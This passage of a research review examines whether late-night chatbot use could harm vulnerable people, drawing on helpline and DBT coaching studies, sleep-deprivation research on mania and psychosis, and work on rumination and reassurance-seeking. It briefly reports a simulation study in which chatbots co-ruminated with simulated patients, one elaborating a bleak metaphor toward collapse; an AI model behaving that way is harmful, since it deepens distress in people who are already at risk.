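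Researchers have also tried green cards with adolescents, whose version let them return to a hospital ward on demand if they felt suicidal. *The effects of interventions preventing self-harm and suicide in children and adolescents*, an overview of systematic reviews, describes one such trial with 105 patients. About 6% of those with a card harmed themselves again within a year, compared with 12% of those without, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out either a large benefit or a doubling of the odds of repeat self-harm.

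The trials provide some evidence that an emergency number helps people after a first episode of self-harm, but less evidence that it helps people who have harmed themselves repeatedly. The French hotline may have helped such people, but its psychologists had specialist training and the patients were already in regular treatment.

### Telephone coaching in dialectical behaviour therapy

Calls between sessions are a standard part of dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), which the psychologist Marsha Linehan developed for people who are chronically suicidal. Patients learn ways to tolerate distress in a skills group and can phone their own therapist for help using them. Prada, Perroud and colleagues (2018), in *Strategies to Deal With Suicide and Non-suicidal Self-Injury in Borderline Personality Disorder*, explain that these patients often find it hard to ask for help and may resort to self-harm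 to get it. They also need practice in applying what they learned in the group to a crisis at home.

Therapists ask patients to call before they harm themselves, while there is still time to try something else. Under the 24-hour rule, a patient who has already self-harmed must wait a day before calling for coaching, although the therapist still acts if the patient's life is in danger. Therapists worry that sympathetic attention right after self-harm could reward it and make it more likely.

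Van Leeuwen, Sinnaeve and colleagues (2021), in *Reviewing the availability, efficacy and clinical utility of Telepsychology*, describe some evidence that dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT) weakens the link between patients' calls and self-harm. In the first DBT trial, the number of calls that DBT patients made was unrelated to how often they harmed themselves, whereas the two were correlated among patients in usual treatment. Both groups made about the same number of calls a month, even though DBT therapists were probably easier to reach.

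Coaching calls are much shorter than therapy sessions, and Linehan recommends keeping them matter-of-fact and focused on skills. In one study of patients with eating disorders, calls lasted six minutes on average and never more than half an hour. In a study of patients with borderline personality disorder, therapists received an average of 2.55 calls a month. Therapists set their own limits on when and how often they take calls, and these limits can vary with the patient and the circumstances. As part of the treatment, therapists teach patients to ask for help in a way that makes the therapist want to talk to them.

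Coaching should also become less necessary over time. *Enhancing Mental Health and Medication Adherence*, which describes a DBT-style programme for men recently diagnosed with HIV, tells staff to teach participants how to prevent crises so that they call less often. A company that earns money from engagement has little reason to set that goal.

It is still uncertain whether telephone coaching improves DBT, and Van Leeuwen and colleagues found no randomised trial of what it adds. In one study, patients who had more contact between sessions were more satisfied, stayed in treatment longer and had a greater reduction in their problems. But this may be because patients who already get on well with their therapist are more willing to call. Many therapists are reluctant to offer the calls. In a study of how clinics in the US Veterans Health Administration introduced DBT, every barrier that staff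 rated as impossible to overcome concerned telephone coaching.

### Why helplines limit frequent callers

Public helplines come closer to a chatbot's availability, because anyone can call at any hour, usually anonymously, and call again the same night. Lifeline, the largest telephone helpline in Australia, commissioned research on frequent callers, whom it defines as people who call 20 or more times a month. *Frequent callers to telephone helplines* (Pirkis, Middleton and colleagues, 2016) analysed 411,725 calls made between December 2011 and May 2013. About 3% of callers, 2,594 people, had made 60% of the calls. They averaged about 95 calls each, compared with fewer than two for everyone else.

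Lipson predicted that few people would have the willpower to ration good help that is always available. The Lifeline figures suggest that most people do use such help sparingly, but that a small minority use it very heavily. The much smaller Dutch trial had a similar pattern, in which nine patients never called and one called more than a hundred times.

Helplines have two reasons for limiting calls from this minority. The first is capacity. In 2014 Lifeline answered only 83% of its crisis calls, and every hour spent with a regular caller could keep several other people from getting through. This hardly applies to a chatbot, which can talk to millions of people at once. The second reason, which does apply to chatbots, is that constant access may encourage a dependence that doesn't help the caller.

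Pirkis and colleagues found that frequent callers to the helpline Lifeline often have serious mental and physical illnesses and little company. In a survey of 69 of them, 59% said they had nobody else to talk to, and 39% were in an immediate crisis. But 86% said they regularly called to let Lifeline know how they were feeling. In longer interviews, some said they called out of habit and could not resist the urge. The researchers concluded that anonymity and unlimited calls reinforce frequent calling.

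Only a few studies have tested ways to respond to frequent calling. Pirkis and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found promising results from limiting the number and length of calls and from assigning a frequent caller to one particular worker. People called less often or for less time, and there was weaker evidence that they became less suicidal. Many of the studies were small or old. A fall in calls is also a poor measure of success, since a strict enough limit will reduce calls whether or not the callers feel better.

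Pirkis and colleagues therefore proposed combining limits on access with more support. Frequent callers who chose to join would have a specially trained worker, agreed times to call and closer links with their family doctor. They would give up unlimited access in return for a steadier relationship, much like the therapeutic frame. A chatbot that simply stopped replying after an hour would take away access without offering anything in its place. Nobody had tested the Pirkis proposal when it was published.

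### How a chatbot differs

The trials provide no clear evidence that being able to reach help at night is harmful in itself. The most worrying result, among British patients with a history of self-harm, could be due to chance. But the trials involved very little contact compared with chatbot use. If the Dutch patients' calls lasted six minutes, the average in the eating-disorder study, 23 calls would add up to less than two and a half hours over three years, and some people spend longer than that with a chatbot in a single evening.

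Buronfosse and colleagues suspect that many patients didn't use the hotline partly because they felt ashamed or feared disturbing someone. Those feelings can keep people from getting help they need, and chatbot users often say they like not bothering anyone. But the same feelings also discourage a person from calling for the fifth time in one night, and a chatbot removes that restraint.

A DBT coach tries to get the patient through the next few hours with a skill they have practised. Once the patient has a plan, the coach can end the call and leave the rest for the next appointment. A general-purpose chatbot has no set stopping point, so a conversation that begins with a suicidal thought can move on to an old argument, then to childhood, and last until morning. The French psychologists also met every month to discuss difficult calls with a supervisor, who could notice when one of them was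 handling a patient badly.

A chatbot could copy some of this with a night-time mode that keeps conversations short, helps the user choose one thing to do next, and then directs them to a person. The results from human services make this worth testing, but they can't show that it would work, because a patient who ends a call with a therapist knows that they will see each other again.

We can learn even less about mania and psychosis from these trials. The Dutch researchers excluded people with bipolar disorder, in which mania occurs, and people with most psychotic disorders. The French hotline trial excluded people with schizophrenia.

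## Sleep loss as a trigger of mania and psychosis

The helpline trials mostly left out mania and psychosis, but sleep researchers have studied both. Their work bears on the argument's second premise, that lost sleep helps bring on these conditions and is not just an early sign of them.

People sleep too little for different reasons. Someone with insomnia wants to sleep and can't. Someone becoming manic sleeps for three hours and feels no need for more. Someone who stays up talking gives up sleep they need and could have had. Late chatbot use often involves this last kind of sleep loss, but much of the research on patients measured insomnia, so its results may not apply.

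### The loop between mania and lost sleep

Wehr, Sack and Rosenthal proposed in *Sleep reduction as a final common pathway in the genesis of mania* (1987) that many different triggers of mania work by reducing sleep. Psychological, social, environmental and drug-related events all seem able to set off an episode, and all can keep a person awake. On this view, a bereavement, an overnight flight and a new medicine could each lead to mania through lost sleep.

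The proposal also describes a loop in which lost sleep starts a manic episode, the episode shortens sleep further, and the shorter sleep makes the mania worse. Wehr and colleagues suggested that this loop could continue after its original cause was gone. For example, a student who stays up for two nights to finish an essay might hand it in on Wednesday and still be unable to sleep on Thursday.

If this is right, the timing of an intervention matters far more than the reason a person is awake. Taking the chatbot away might prevent an episode, but it would do much less once the loop had become self-sustaining.

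A little evidence from treatment supports the point about timing. *From Pharmacological Trigger to Manic State* (Park, 2026), a review of how medicines bring on mania, cites research in which keeping manic patients in the dark made their symptoms fade faster, but only within two weeks of the start of the episode. Park considers this consistent with a loop that strengthens as it runs. But besides lengthening sleep, darkness shifts the body clock and leaves a patient with much less to do.

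Park also describes a plausible biological route from sleep loss to mania. After one night without sleep, brain scans show changes consistent with a greater release of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward and motivation, and the brain responds more strongly to rewards. Drugs that raise dopamine can bring on mania, and drugs that block certain dopamine receptors are the most reliable treatments for it. Mice with a mutation in a body-clock gene sleep less, become hyperactive and find sugar and cocaine more rewarding. Lithium, a standard drug for bipolar disorder, returns them to normal. But researchers have not found a matching single-gene fault that causes mania in people.

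*Vulnerability to bipolar disorder is linked to sleep and sleepiness* outlines a different explanation for the loop. Some people with bipolar disorder may struggle to stay alert and may seek out excitement and activity to compensate, which makes them lose more sleep. If so, part of their apparent energy is an effort to fight off drowsiness. A chatbot that answers instantly at three in the morning would then be a convenient source of stimulation, though this link to chatbots is speculative.

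### Keeping depressed patients awake on purpose

The most direct evidence that sleep loss can trigger mania comes from a treatment for depression. Psychiatrists sometimes keep depressed patients awake for a night because it can lift their mood very quickly. According to Park, more than half of depressed patients improve after one night without sleep, but 83% of those who improve without medication relapse after one night of recovery sleep. In people with bipolar disorder, whose depressions alternate with periods of high mood, the improvement can turn into mania.

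*Rate of switch from depression into mania after therapeutic sleep deprivation* (Colombo, Benedetti and Smeraldi, 1999) reports on 206 patients with bipolar depression. Each patient went through three cycles of sleep deprivation, some with medication and some without. About one patient in nine switched: ten (4.85%) into mania and 12 (5.83%) into hypomania, a milder form of mania.

The study largely avoids the problem of reverse causation, because the patients were awake for their treatment and not because a manic episode had already started. But all 206 were deprived of sleep, so the study cannot show how many would have switched to mania anyway. Bipolar depression sometimes switches to mania without an obvious trigger, and the patients' medicines could have prevented some switches or caused others. Colombo and colleagues noted that the rates were similar to those seen with antidepressant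 drugs. *Sleep and psychiatric disorders*, a 2025 review, gives 5 to 10% as the usual rate of switching after this treatment.

Nearly nine in ten of these patients did not switch into mania after sleep deprivation, although their diagnosis made them vulnerable and they lost far more sleep than most people lose to phone use.

Case reports suggest that mania can follow lost sleep even in people with no history of bipolar disorder. *Is SARS-CoV-2 a Risk Factor of Bipolar Disorder?*, a review of possible triggers, describes four patients whom Wehr and colleagues reported in 1987. Some had bipolar disorder or depression and others had no earlier diagnosis, but all became manic or hypomanic after losing one to several nights of sleep. The review also mentions previously healthy people who became manic after days of sharply reduced sleep and recovered soon after they began sleeping normally. These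 reports can't show how often sleep loss leads to mania, because clinicians don't write up people who lose sleep and only become tired.

Experiments with healthy volunteers have had mixed results. *Disrupting Sleep* (Reeve, Emsley and colleagues, 2017) summarises two short ones. In one, 25 volunteers recruited from the military stayed awake for 56 hours and became more anxious, depressed and paranoid, but showed no increase in manic symptoms. In the other, 24 students who missed one night's sleep had distorted perceptions and disorganised thoughts, but also showed no sign of mania. With so few volunteers, both could easily have missed a rare reaction. *Vulnerability to bipolar disorder is linked to sleep and sleepiness* cites other research, in healthy people, patients and animals, suggesting that sleep deprivation can induce mania or hypomania. Mania does not seem to be a healthy person's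 usual reaction to one or two nights awake, but nobody can rule it out.

### Trigger or first symptom?

The Bipolar Disorder Research Network, a British research programme, interviewed 3,140 people with bipolar disorder about what had triggered their past episodes. A fifth said that sleep loss had triggered a period of high mood, and 11% said it had triggered depression. One in four people with bipolar I disorder, who have had full manic episodes, named sleep loss as a trigger of high mood, compared with about one in ten of those with bipolar II, whose high moods stop at hypomania. Women reported it more often than men.

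The network also studied mothers, since a new baby disrupts sleep whatever the mother's state of mind. *Sleep and Postpartum Psychosis*, a review, describes the network's interviews with 870 women with bipolar disorder who had given birth. The 220 women who named sleep loss as a trigger of their episodes had more than twice the odds of having had postpartum psychosis, a severe illness that begins soon after childbirth. However, nobody measured how much these women slept after the birth, so the result shows only that women who report being sensitive to sleep loss are at higher risk.

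People's memories are weak evidence of whether sleep loss triggered an episode. *Trauma, Hyperarousal, and Sleep*, a 2026 review, cautions that the network's findings rely on people's recollections of their own episodes and do not show that sleep loss always leads to relapse. A person who remembers sleeping three hours a night in the week before a hospital admission may be remembering the cause of the episode or its beginning. When researchers ask about early symptoms instead of triggers, far more people mention sleep. *Sleep Disturbances in the Prodromal Phase of Mood Episodes* (Knapen, Snippe and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of such studies. In the typical study, 77% of patients reported disturbed sleep as an early symptom of mania, compared with 24% for depression.

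Recording sleep and mood as they happen avoids relying on memory. Lewis, Tilling and colleagues (2023), in *The dynamic interplay between sleep and mood*, analysed 21 months of weekly questionnaires from 649 people with bipolar disorder. They tested whether weeks when a person's insomnia was worse than their own average tended to come before weeks when their manic symptoms were stronger than their average.

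On average, insomnia did not predict manic symptoms the following week. The effect was 0.007 on a standardised scale where 0 means no link, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.003 to 0.015. Manic symptoms predicted the next week's insomnia only very weakly (0.013), though this effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. Insomnia predicted slightly worse depression a week later (0.022), and depression predicted later insomnia more strongly (0.065). This large study therefore gives little support to the idea that poor sleep regularly sets off mania.

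This evidence is not decisive, partly because it averages across people who differed. Insomnia was followed by more manic symptoms in people with bipolar I, and by slightly fewer in people with bipolar II. The link was also stronger in women than in men, which matches what people said in the interviews. Lewis and colleagues cite an earlier study of 59 people in which shorter sleep predicted more manic symptoms the next day, but only in 34% of the participants. A weekly questionnaire could miss changes that happen that quickly. The researchers also had no information about medication, so they couldn't tell whether some people prevented an episode by taking something when they noticed they were sleeping badly.

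The wording of the questions matters even more for chatbots. The questionnaire asked about trouble falling asleep, waking in the night and waking too early. A woman who chose to talk to a chatbot until 4 a.m. and then slept soundly until 7 might have reported little or no insomnia, despite losing half a night's sleep. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who stay up by choice or feel that they no longer need sleep.

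Knapen and colleagues measured sleep with wrist monitors that record movement. Thirteen Dutch patients with bipolar I disorder wore a monitor for 180 days and rated their mood every evening. Eight had a mood episode after a stable period long enough for comparison, and three of those episodes were manic. In the two weeks before becoming manic, one patient had an unusually short night, another had an unusually long one, and the third showed no unusual sleep. Such changes were no more common before mood episodes than during stable periods.

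The study was also meant to establish whether sleep or mood changed first, but its results could not separate the two. Three manic episodes were probably too few to settle the question, and all eight patients were taking mood stabilisers, which may have weakened any effect of a bad night. The study does show that even continuous monitoring doesn't easily reveal a warning pattern. A chatbot company that saw only when a user was typing would find one even harder to detect.

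If lost sleep helps cause mania, improving sleep should prevent some episodes. *Vulnerability to bipolar disorder is linked to sleep and sleepiness* cites a study in which cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, given between episodes, led to fewer relapses into mania or hypomania, which supports a causal role. *Increased sleep duration precedes the improvement of other symptom domains* provides weaker evidence from hospital charts, finding that patients treated for mania began sleeping longer before their other symptoms eased. But many drugs used for mania cause drowsiness, so sleep might improve first even if it played no part in the recovery.

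Short sleep can be both a symptom and a cause of an episode in the same person, as in the loop that Wehr and colleagues described. A chatbot could therefore contribute to an episode without having started it, if the extra hours awake make the episode more likely, longer or more severe. The evidence for these effects is reasonable for whole nights of lost sleep in people with bipolar disorder, but thin for smaller losses.

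### Psychosis after days without sleep

The evidence on psychosis is more experimental, and includes studies that no ethics committee would approve today. *Severe Sleep Deprivation Causes Hallucinations and a Gradual Progression Toward Psychosis* (Waters, Chiu and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 21 studies in which 760 people went without sleep for 24 hours to 11 nights. Many date from the first half of the twentieth century or soon after. Some volunteers stayed awake in laboratories and military camps, and a few for radio marathons.

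The symptoms appeared in much the same order from one study to the next.

| Time awake | What typically appeared |
|---|---|
| Under 24 hours | Little or no change in perception |
| 24 to 48 hours | Distorted vision, anxiety, irritability, a sense of being detached from oneself, losing track of time |
| 48 to 90 hours | Complex hallucinations and disordered thinking |
| After 72 hours | Delusions |
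| Around the fifth day | A state resembling acute psychosis or delirium |

At first people doubted what they saw. As the experiences continued, people gradually accepted them as real and then developed delusions. One volunteer became convinced that the others in the experiment were plotting to stab him. Another believed he was carrying out secret missions for the president.

Perceptions changed in all but one of the studies, though not always in every participant. In the largest study, 350 soldiers went 112 hours without sleep, and 11% had perceptual changes. In a smaller study, all 27 students had them after 100 hours. The symptoms also differed from those of schizophrenia, a psychotic illness in which people typically hear voices. Sleepless volunteers mostly saw things, with visual changes appearing in 90% of the studies and changes in hearing in only a third.

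Most volunteers recovered once they had slept. Seven studies reported full recovery, and one volunteer seemed quite normal after a single night of sleep. In five other studies, some people were still confused, low, manic or deluded days or even weeks later. Two of those five studies had only one participant each, and both turned out to have a history of mental illness. Waters and colleagues see this as a sign that sleep deprivation can do lasting damage to people who are already vulnerable.

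The experimenters controlled how long participants slept, so these studies show that extreme sleep loss can cause psychotic symptoms in healthy people. They are less useful for judging the effect of a chatbot. Nearly nine in ten participants were men, many of them soldiers, and the experiments were stressful in ways unrelated to sleep. More importantly, very few people will stay awake for three days just because a chatbot keeps answering. Someone who does is quite likely to be manic already or to have taken a stimulant.

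Only one study found no changes in perception, and its conditions were closer to ordinary life. The 14 participants were medical interns who slept briefly during a 32-hour shift. Even a little sleep may have protected them, although Waters and colleagues point out that doctors might not want to admit to hallucinating at work.

### Three nights of going to bed late

Reeve and colleagues ran an experiment much closer to late-night phone use. They recruited 68 healthy people aged 18 to 30 who normally slept well, and asked them to sleep only four hours a night for three nights. In another week the same people slept as they liked, and the order of the two weeks was random. Participants cut their sleep by going to bed later, so someone who usually slept from eleven to seven would stay up until three and still get up at seven. The researchers texted them every hour to check that they were awake,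 and participants went to work or lectures as usual.

The participants did not manage to keep to four hours of sleep. Their wrist monitors recorded an average of 5 hours 15 minutes a night, compared with 6 hours 58 minutes in the normal week, a loss of about an hour and three-quarters. In their diaries, they reported losing nearly three and a half hours a night. The true loss is probably in between, because the monitors can mistake a tired person sitting still for a sleeping one.

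After the three short nights, the participants were more paranoid (*d* = 0.38), had more hallucination-like experiences (*d* = 0.87) and found it harder to think in an organised way (*d* = 0.64) than after normal sleep. A *d* of 1 means that the average score moved by one standard deviation, which is a large change, and 0.2 is usually considered small. Grandiosity, an inflated sense of one's own importance that is common in mania, did not change (*d* = 0.002).

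Those effect sizes can be misleading because the participants were healthy and started with very low scores. The average hallucination score rose from 0.4 to 1.2 on a scale that runs to 45. Every change stayed within the normal range, and nobody became psychotic. The participants also knew which week they were losing sleep, so some may have reported odd experiences because they expected to have them. Even so, three late nights produced a measurable change, and it was larger in people who had more such experiences at the start. Reeve and colleagues suggest that the effect could be more severe in a more vulnerable group, but they did not test one.

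The experiment also suggests how lost sleep makes people suspicious. The short nights raised depression, anxiety and stress considerably, and the rise in each could account statistically for more than 90% of the rise in paranoia. (The three overlap, so their shares can't be added together.) Poorer memory explained almost none of it. For hallucinations, only stress accounted for a reliable share of the increase, at 43%. If this explanation is right, a tired person becomes anxious and low, and then starts to see threats in what other people do. Someone who stays up talking to a chatbot about a frightening subject may become anxious from both the tiredness and the conversation.

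### Treating insomnia to reduce paranoia

If lost sleep contributes to psychotic experiences, restoring sleep should reduce them. Freeman, Sheaves and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The effects of improving sleep on mental health (OASIS)*, a trial of 3,755 students with insomnia at 26 British universities. They randomly assigned half to an online course of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia and half to their usual care, which for most meant little or nothing. The course had six weekly sessions of about 20 minutes, led by an animated therapist.

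At ten weeks the treated students were sleeping much better than the others. Their paranoia scores were 2.22 points lower on a scale from 16 to 80, and their hallucination scores were 1.58 points lower on a scale from 0 to 45. These differences were small, but they were still present at 22 weeks. The table compares the trial's results with those of the experiment with short nights. A plus sign means the symptom got worse, and a minus sign means it eased.

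| Symptom | Three short nights, Reeve and colleagues (*d*) | Insomnia treatment at ten weeks, Freeman and colleagues (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Paranoia | +0.38 | −0.19 |
| Hallucinations | +0.87 | −0.24 |
| Depression | +0.78 | −0.48 |
| Anxiety | +1.00 | −0.33 |
| Manic symptoms | Not measured | +0.31 |

Depriving people of sleep and restoring it had opposite effects on the first four symptoms, as we would expect if sleep were a cause.

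The therapy might also have reduced paranoia in ways that didn't depend on sleep. Its sessions taught relaxation and ways to let worries pass, which could calm a suspicious person whether or not they slept better. Freeman and colleagues therefore used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through one particular step. The whole effect in this analysis was a 2.27-point drop in paranoia. They then adjusted for how well each student was sleeping, in effect comparing treated and untreated students who slept equally well, and the difference shrank to 0.97 points. The other 1.3 points, or 58% of the effect, was associated with better sleep. For hallucinations, the share was 39%.

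They also looked at the order of events. Better sleep at three weeks accounted for 30% of the course's effect on paranoia at ten weeks. In the reverse analysis, lower paranoia at three weeks accounted for only 3.8% of the later improvement in sleep. This difference is weaker evidence about direction than it appears, because the course was designed to improve sleep and changed it almost six times as much as it changed paranoia. The small change in paranoia could never have explained much of the large change in sleep.

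A further weakness of the method is that it randomized who received the therapy but not whose sleep improved. A student who fell in love in week two might have slept better and trusted people more, and the analysis would attribute the increased trust to better sleep. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out reverse causation. The experiment by Reeve and colleagues helps here because it changed sleep directly and paranoia followed.

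Half the students dropped out of the assessments, more of them from the treatment group, and only 18% of that group reached the sixth session. The main results held under cautious assumptions about the missing students. The implications for illness are less clear. Treated students were much less likely to score above a questionnaire's cut-off for high risk of psychosis (odds ratio 0.26), but no less likely to be in contact with mental health services. Almost all the students' experiences were mild to begin with. *Sleep and schizophrenia*, a 2020 review, calls the trial the most definitive evidence so far that insomnia contributes to paranoia and hallucinations, but says the trial's main limitation is that the students were not patients.

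Studies of people closer to psychosis have been too small to fill that gap. Freeman and colleagues describe an earlier pilot trial that treated insomnia in 50 patients with current delusions or hallucinations. The patients slept much better, but the trial was too small to show whether their psychotic symptoms changed. *Treating Sleep Problems in Young People at Ultra-High Risk of Psychosis* reports on 11 young people who completed a sleep treatment. Their paranoia decreased (*d* = 0.6), as did their hallucinations (*d* = 0.3), but the study had no comparison group, and people who seek help at a bad time often improve anyway.

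The last row of the table does not fit the idea that better sleep protects against mania. Treated students scored 0.93 points higher than the others on a 20-point mania questionnaire, and had twice the odds of passing its cut-off for a manic episode. Freeman and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire may have picked up ordinary well-being, since its questions cover cheerfulness, confidence and activity. The therapy itself could also have raised the scores. From the third session, it has people spend less time in bed so that they sleep more soundly, which can shorten sleep for a while. That would fit the theory of Wehr and colleagues, but only 36% of the treated students reached the third session, which limits how much this could explain. The trial found no sign that treating insomnia lowers manic symptoms in students, and it was not designed to test this in people with bipolar disorder.

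### How much sleep, and whose

Poor sleep is too common to cause either illness on its own. Waters and colleagues estimate that 10 to 30% of people have long-term trouble sleeping, and most of them never become manic or psychotic. Park also objects to sleep loss as an explanation of mania because sleep loss is widespread and mania is rare.

Sleep loss can do serious harm even if, as the objection suggests, it mostly brings on illness in people who are already vulnerable. Suppose 200,000 people in a city sleep badly, and 2,000 of them have bipolar disorder. If poor sleep tipped one in ten of those 2,000 into mania each year, it would cause 200 serious episodes, while 99.9% of the city's bad sleepers would be unaffected. A chatbot with a billion users could likewise do serious harm through lost sleep even if the average user was only tired the next morning.

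The amount of sleep lost also matters, and the studies of mania and psychosis tested very different amounts. Patients in the study by Colombo and colleagues were deliberately kept awake for whole nights, and about one in nine switched. Healthy volunteers developed full delusions after around three days awake. Losing one or two hours of sleep a night, or perhaps three, for a few nights made healthy young people slightly more paranoid and noticeably more anxious. None of these experiments cut two hours of sleep a night from people with bipolar disorder or a history of psychosis, which would tell us most about late chatbot use. Some indirect evidence suggests that such people are sensitive to smaller changes. Waters and colleagues cite clinical studies in which patients' psychotic symptoms worsened about a day after they slept less.

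*Sleep and psychiatric disorders* reports that in studies that followed people with bipolar disorder, irregular sleep (bedtimes and hours that vary from night to night) predicted relapse even while the person was well, and average sleep length was less informative. Irregular sleep could be an early sign of relapse, so this does not prove that it does harm. But average sleep length can hide this irregularity. A man who sleeps eight hours on most nights and three on Fridays and Saturdays, when he stays up with a chatbot, still averages more than six and a half hours, which would give little hint of a problem.

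## Rumination, worry and repeated reassurance

People who talk to a chatbot through the night lose sleep, and they also have hours to go over whatever is troubling them. The argument's third premise is that more of this rumination deepens or prolongs a crisis. But rumination is easy to confuse with other ways of dwelling on a problem, some of which are useful.

Suppose a woman emails her manager one evening to turn down a project. At midnight she still has no reply, so she asks a chatbot whether the email offended her manager. By six in the morning she has asked forty times, with many other messages in between.

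| What she is doing | What she might type | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Problem-solving | "Help me write a line to send her tomorrow." | A finished message |
| Emotional processing | "I feel ashamed, and I think it's because I hate letting people down." | Recognising the feeling and letting it be |
| Worry | "What if she takes me off the team?" | Nothing obvious, because she can always imagine another bad outcome |
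| Rumination | "Why do I always upset people?" | Nothing obvious, because no answer settles it |
| Reassurance-seeking | "Are you sure it didn't sound rude?" | A feeling of certainty, which soon fades |

Worry is repeated negative thinking about things that might go wrong. According to *Does Repetitive Negative Thinking Influence Alcohol Use?*, it differs from rumination mainly in that it concerns future threats rather than past losses. Both are repetitive, abstract and hard to control, and both worsen mood, so researchers often study them together as "repetitive negative thinking".

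Co-rumination involves a second party. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) defines it as excessive, repetitive discussion of personal problems that rehashes negative feelings without focusing on solutions. If the woman and the chatbot spend an hour discussing why she always upsets people, they are co-ruminating.

Reassurance-seeking has a narrower aim. The person wants someone else to confirm that harm has not happened, will not happen or would not be their fault, as Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026) explain in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*. In interviews for *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or severe health anxiety described seeking reassurance as time-consuming and hard to resist. Some also used it to pass responsibility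 to the other person.

The wording of a question does not show which of these a person is doing. Asking once whether an email sounds rude is a sensible way to get a second opinion. Zaboski and colleagues suggest looking at how the person knew when to stop. The woman was solving a problem if she stopped after three questions because she had a message ready for the morning, but she was seeking reassurance if she carried on until an answer felt right. The chatbot cannot know what her manager thought, so its fortieth answer adds little to its first.

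### Eight minutes of rumination

The psychologist Susan Nolen-Hoeksema proposed in her response styles theory that how people respond to a low mood affects how long it lasts. Some people ruminate, focusing passively on their distress, its causes and its consequences, while others act on the problem or turn to another activity. *Repetitive negative thinking mediates the relationship between addictive Facebook use and suicide-related outcomes* summarises experiments showing that rumination makes thinking more negative, reduces motivation and interferes with problem-solving. After two hours of ruminating, the woman might remember every other email she regrets and feel less able to write to her manager, which leaves her with more to ruminate about.

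Nolen-Hoeksema and Morrow devised a way to make people ruminate in a laboratory. *The Potential of Wearable Sensors for Detecting Cognitive Rumination* describes a task in which participants spend eight minutes on 45 prompts to think about things like what their feelings might mean or how quickly they are thinking. People in a comparison group picture something unrelated to themselves. *The impact of rumination on fibromyalgia pain after physical activity* describes a version in which this group imagines a large black umbrella or the layout of a classroom.

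The rumination prompts are deliberately neutral, but they make people who already feel low feel significantly worse. Nolen-Hoeksema attributed this to their having more negative thoughts and feelings to focus on. Because the experimenters decide who ruminates, the results are evidence that rumination causes the drop in mood.

A chatbot that asks an unhappy user what they think a feeling means gives them something close to one of these prompts, and could make them feel worse. Many users may already be in the vulnerable state, since *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) found more self-focused and late-night conversations among people with more symptoms of depression.

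Accurate replies may not protect these users. Studies cited in *Efficacy of cognitive behavioral therapy in treating repetitive negative thinking* suggest that the process of repetitive thinking predicts mental illness better than its content does. In *Development and validation of experimental induction tasks for worry and rumination*, a task built around each participant's own concerns raised rumination far above its resting level (*d* = 2.25). A similar worry task also raised rumination (*d* = 1.07), which suggests that worry easily leads to rumination.

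The laboratory evidence covers minutes of rumination, but the claim about chatbots concerns hours and weeks. Five hours of rumination might be far worse than eight minutes, or people might get bored and stop. Researchers also disagree about whether rumination is a separate cause of depression. *Brooding and neuroticism are strongly interrelated manifestations of the phenome of depression* presents a statistical model in which brooding, insomnia, anxiety and suicidal behaviour are expressions of the same underlying depression. If that is right, a depressed man's all-night brooding with a chatbot may reflect how ill he is without making him worse.

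Rumination and negative mood seem to reinforce each other in daily life. *Moment-to-moment interaction between affectivity and coping behaviours in bipolar disorder* reports on 46 people who repeatedly recorded their moods and behaviour. Negative mood predicted more rumination at the next check, and rumination predicted more negative mood. The study was not an experiment, however, so something else, such as an argument at work, could have caused both.

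### Going over it together

The psychologist Amanda Rose introduced the idea of co-rumination in *Co-Rumination in the Friendships of Girls and Boys* (2002), a questionnaire study of 608 schoolchildren. Children who co-ruminated more had closer and better friendships, but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Girls reported co-ruminating more than boys.

The study measured everything at once, so unhappy children may just have had more to talk about. But if co-rumination brings friends closer while making them more distressed, neither friend has much reason to stop. A user's feeling that a chatbot understands them would then be poor evidence that the conversation is helping.

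Conversations between friends eventually end, if only because someone needs to sleep. In *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), an analysis of Reddit posts, users valued ChatGPT because it was always available and answered without judgment or exhaustion.

Researchers have so far studied co-rumination with chatbots mainly by simulation. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* used software to simulate patients talking to ChatGPT, Character.AI and other systems. The researchers examined transcripts flagged for "severe psychological decompensation", a collapse in the simulated patient's mental state, and identified co-rumination as the main driver. In one case the chatbot kept extending a patient's metaphor until the patient concluded that they were strapped into a device fuelled by their own life.

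This shows one way a conversation can go wrong, but not how often it happens. The researchers looked for the cause in conversations that had ended badly, and co-rumination may also have been common in conversations that ended well. Simulated patients also never get tired or interrupted, as real users do. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) suggests that long dialogues may increase rumination in real users, but it offers this as a possible mechanism and presents a single case.

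### Worry and persecutory delusions

Research on psychosis has focused more on worry than on rumination, particularly in people with persecutory delusions, who falsely believe that others intend to harm them. The theory is that worry brings implausible ideas to mind, keeps them there and makes them more distressing. *Advances in understanding and treating persecutory delusions* quotes a patient who would "sit and think" and then get "paranoider and paranoider". The review also cites a national survey in which worry predicted new paranoid thoughts over the following 18 months, and a study of daily life in which worry came before delusional thinking. This order fits the theory, but a third factor, such as a frightening neighbour, could cause both the worry and the paranoia.

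An experiment avoids that problem. In *The interaction of affective with psychotic processes*, Freeman, Startup and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 67 patients with persecutory delusions to a worry exercise (20 patients), a relaxation exercise (25) or reading magazines (22). Patients in the worry group chose their two main everyday worries, leaving out paranoid ones. The experimenter asked what worried them about the first, then what worried them about that answer, and so on for at least ten steps, before doing the same with the second. Finally, the patients worried as intensely as they could for five minutes.

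The worry group afterwards reported about twice as many strange experiences as the magazine group on one of two scales (5.0 compared with 2.5). These included feeling detached from themselves and feeling that recent events had happened long ago. Hallucinations and the tendency to jump to conclusions did not increase. Freeman and colleagues consider the strange experiences important because people may explain them with delusions, but the experiment did not test whether the patients' delusions grew stronger. The exercise also made patients more anxious and less happy, so worry alone may not have produced the effect.

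The questions sound much like ordinary sympathy. A chatbot that responds to each fear by asking what worries the user about it could accidentally take them through the same ten steps. Nothing would prompt it to stop at ten, whereas the experimenters offered patients the relaxation exercise afterwards.

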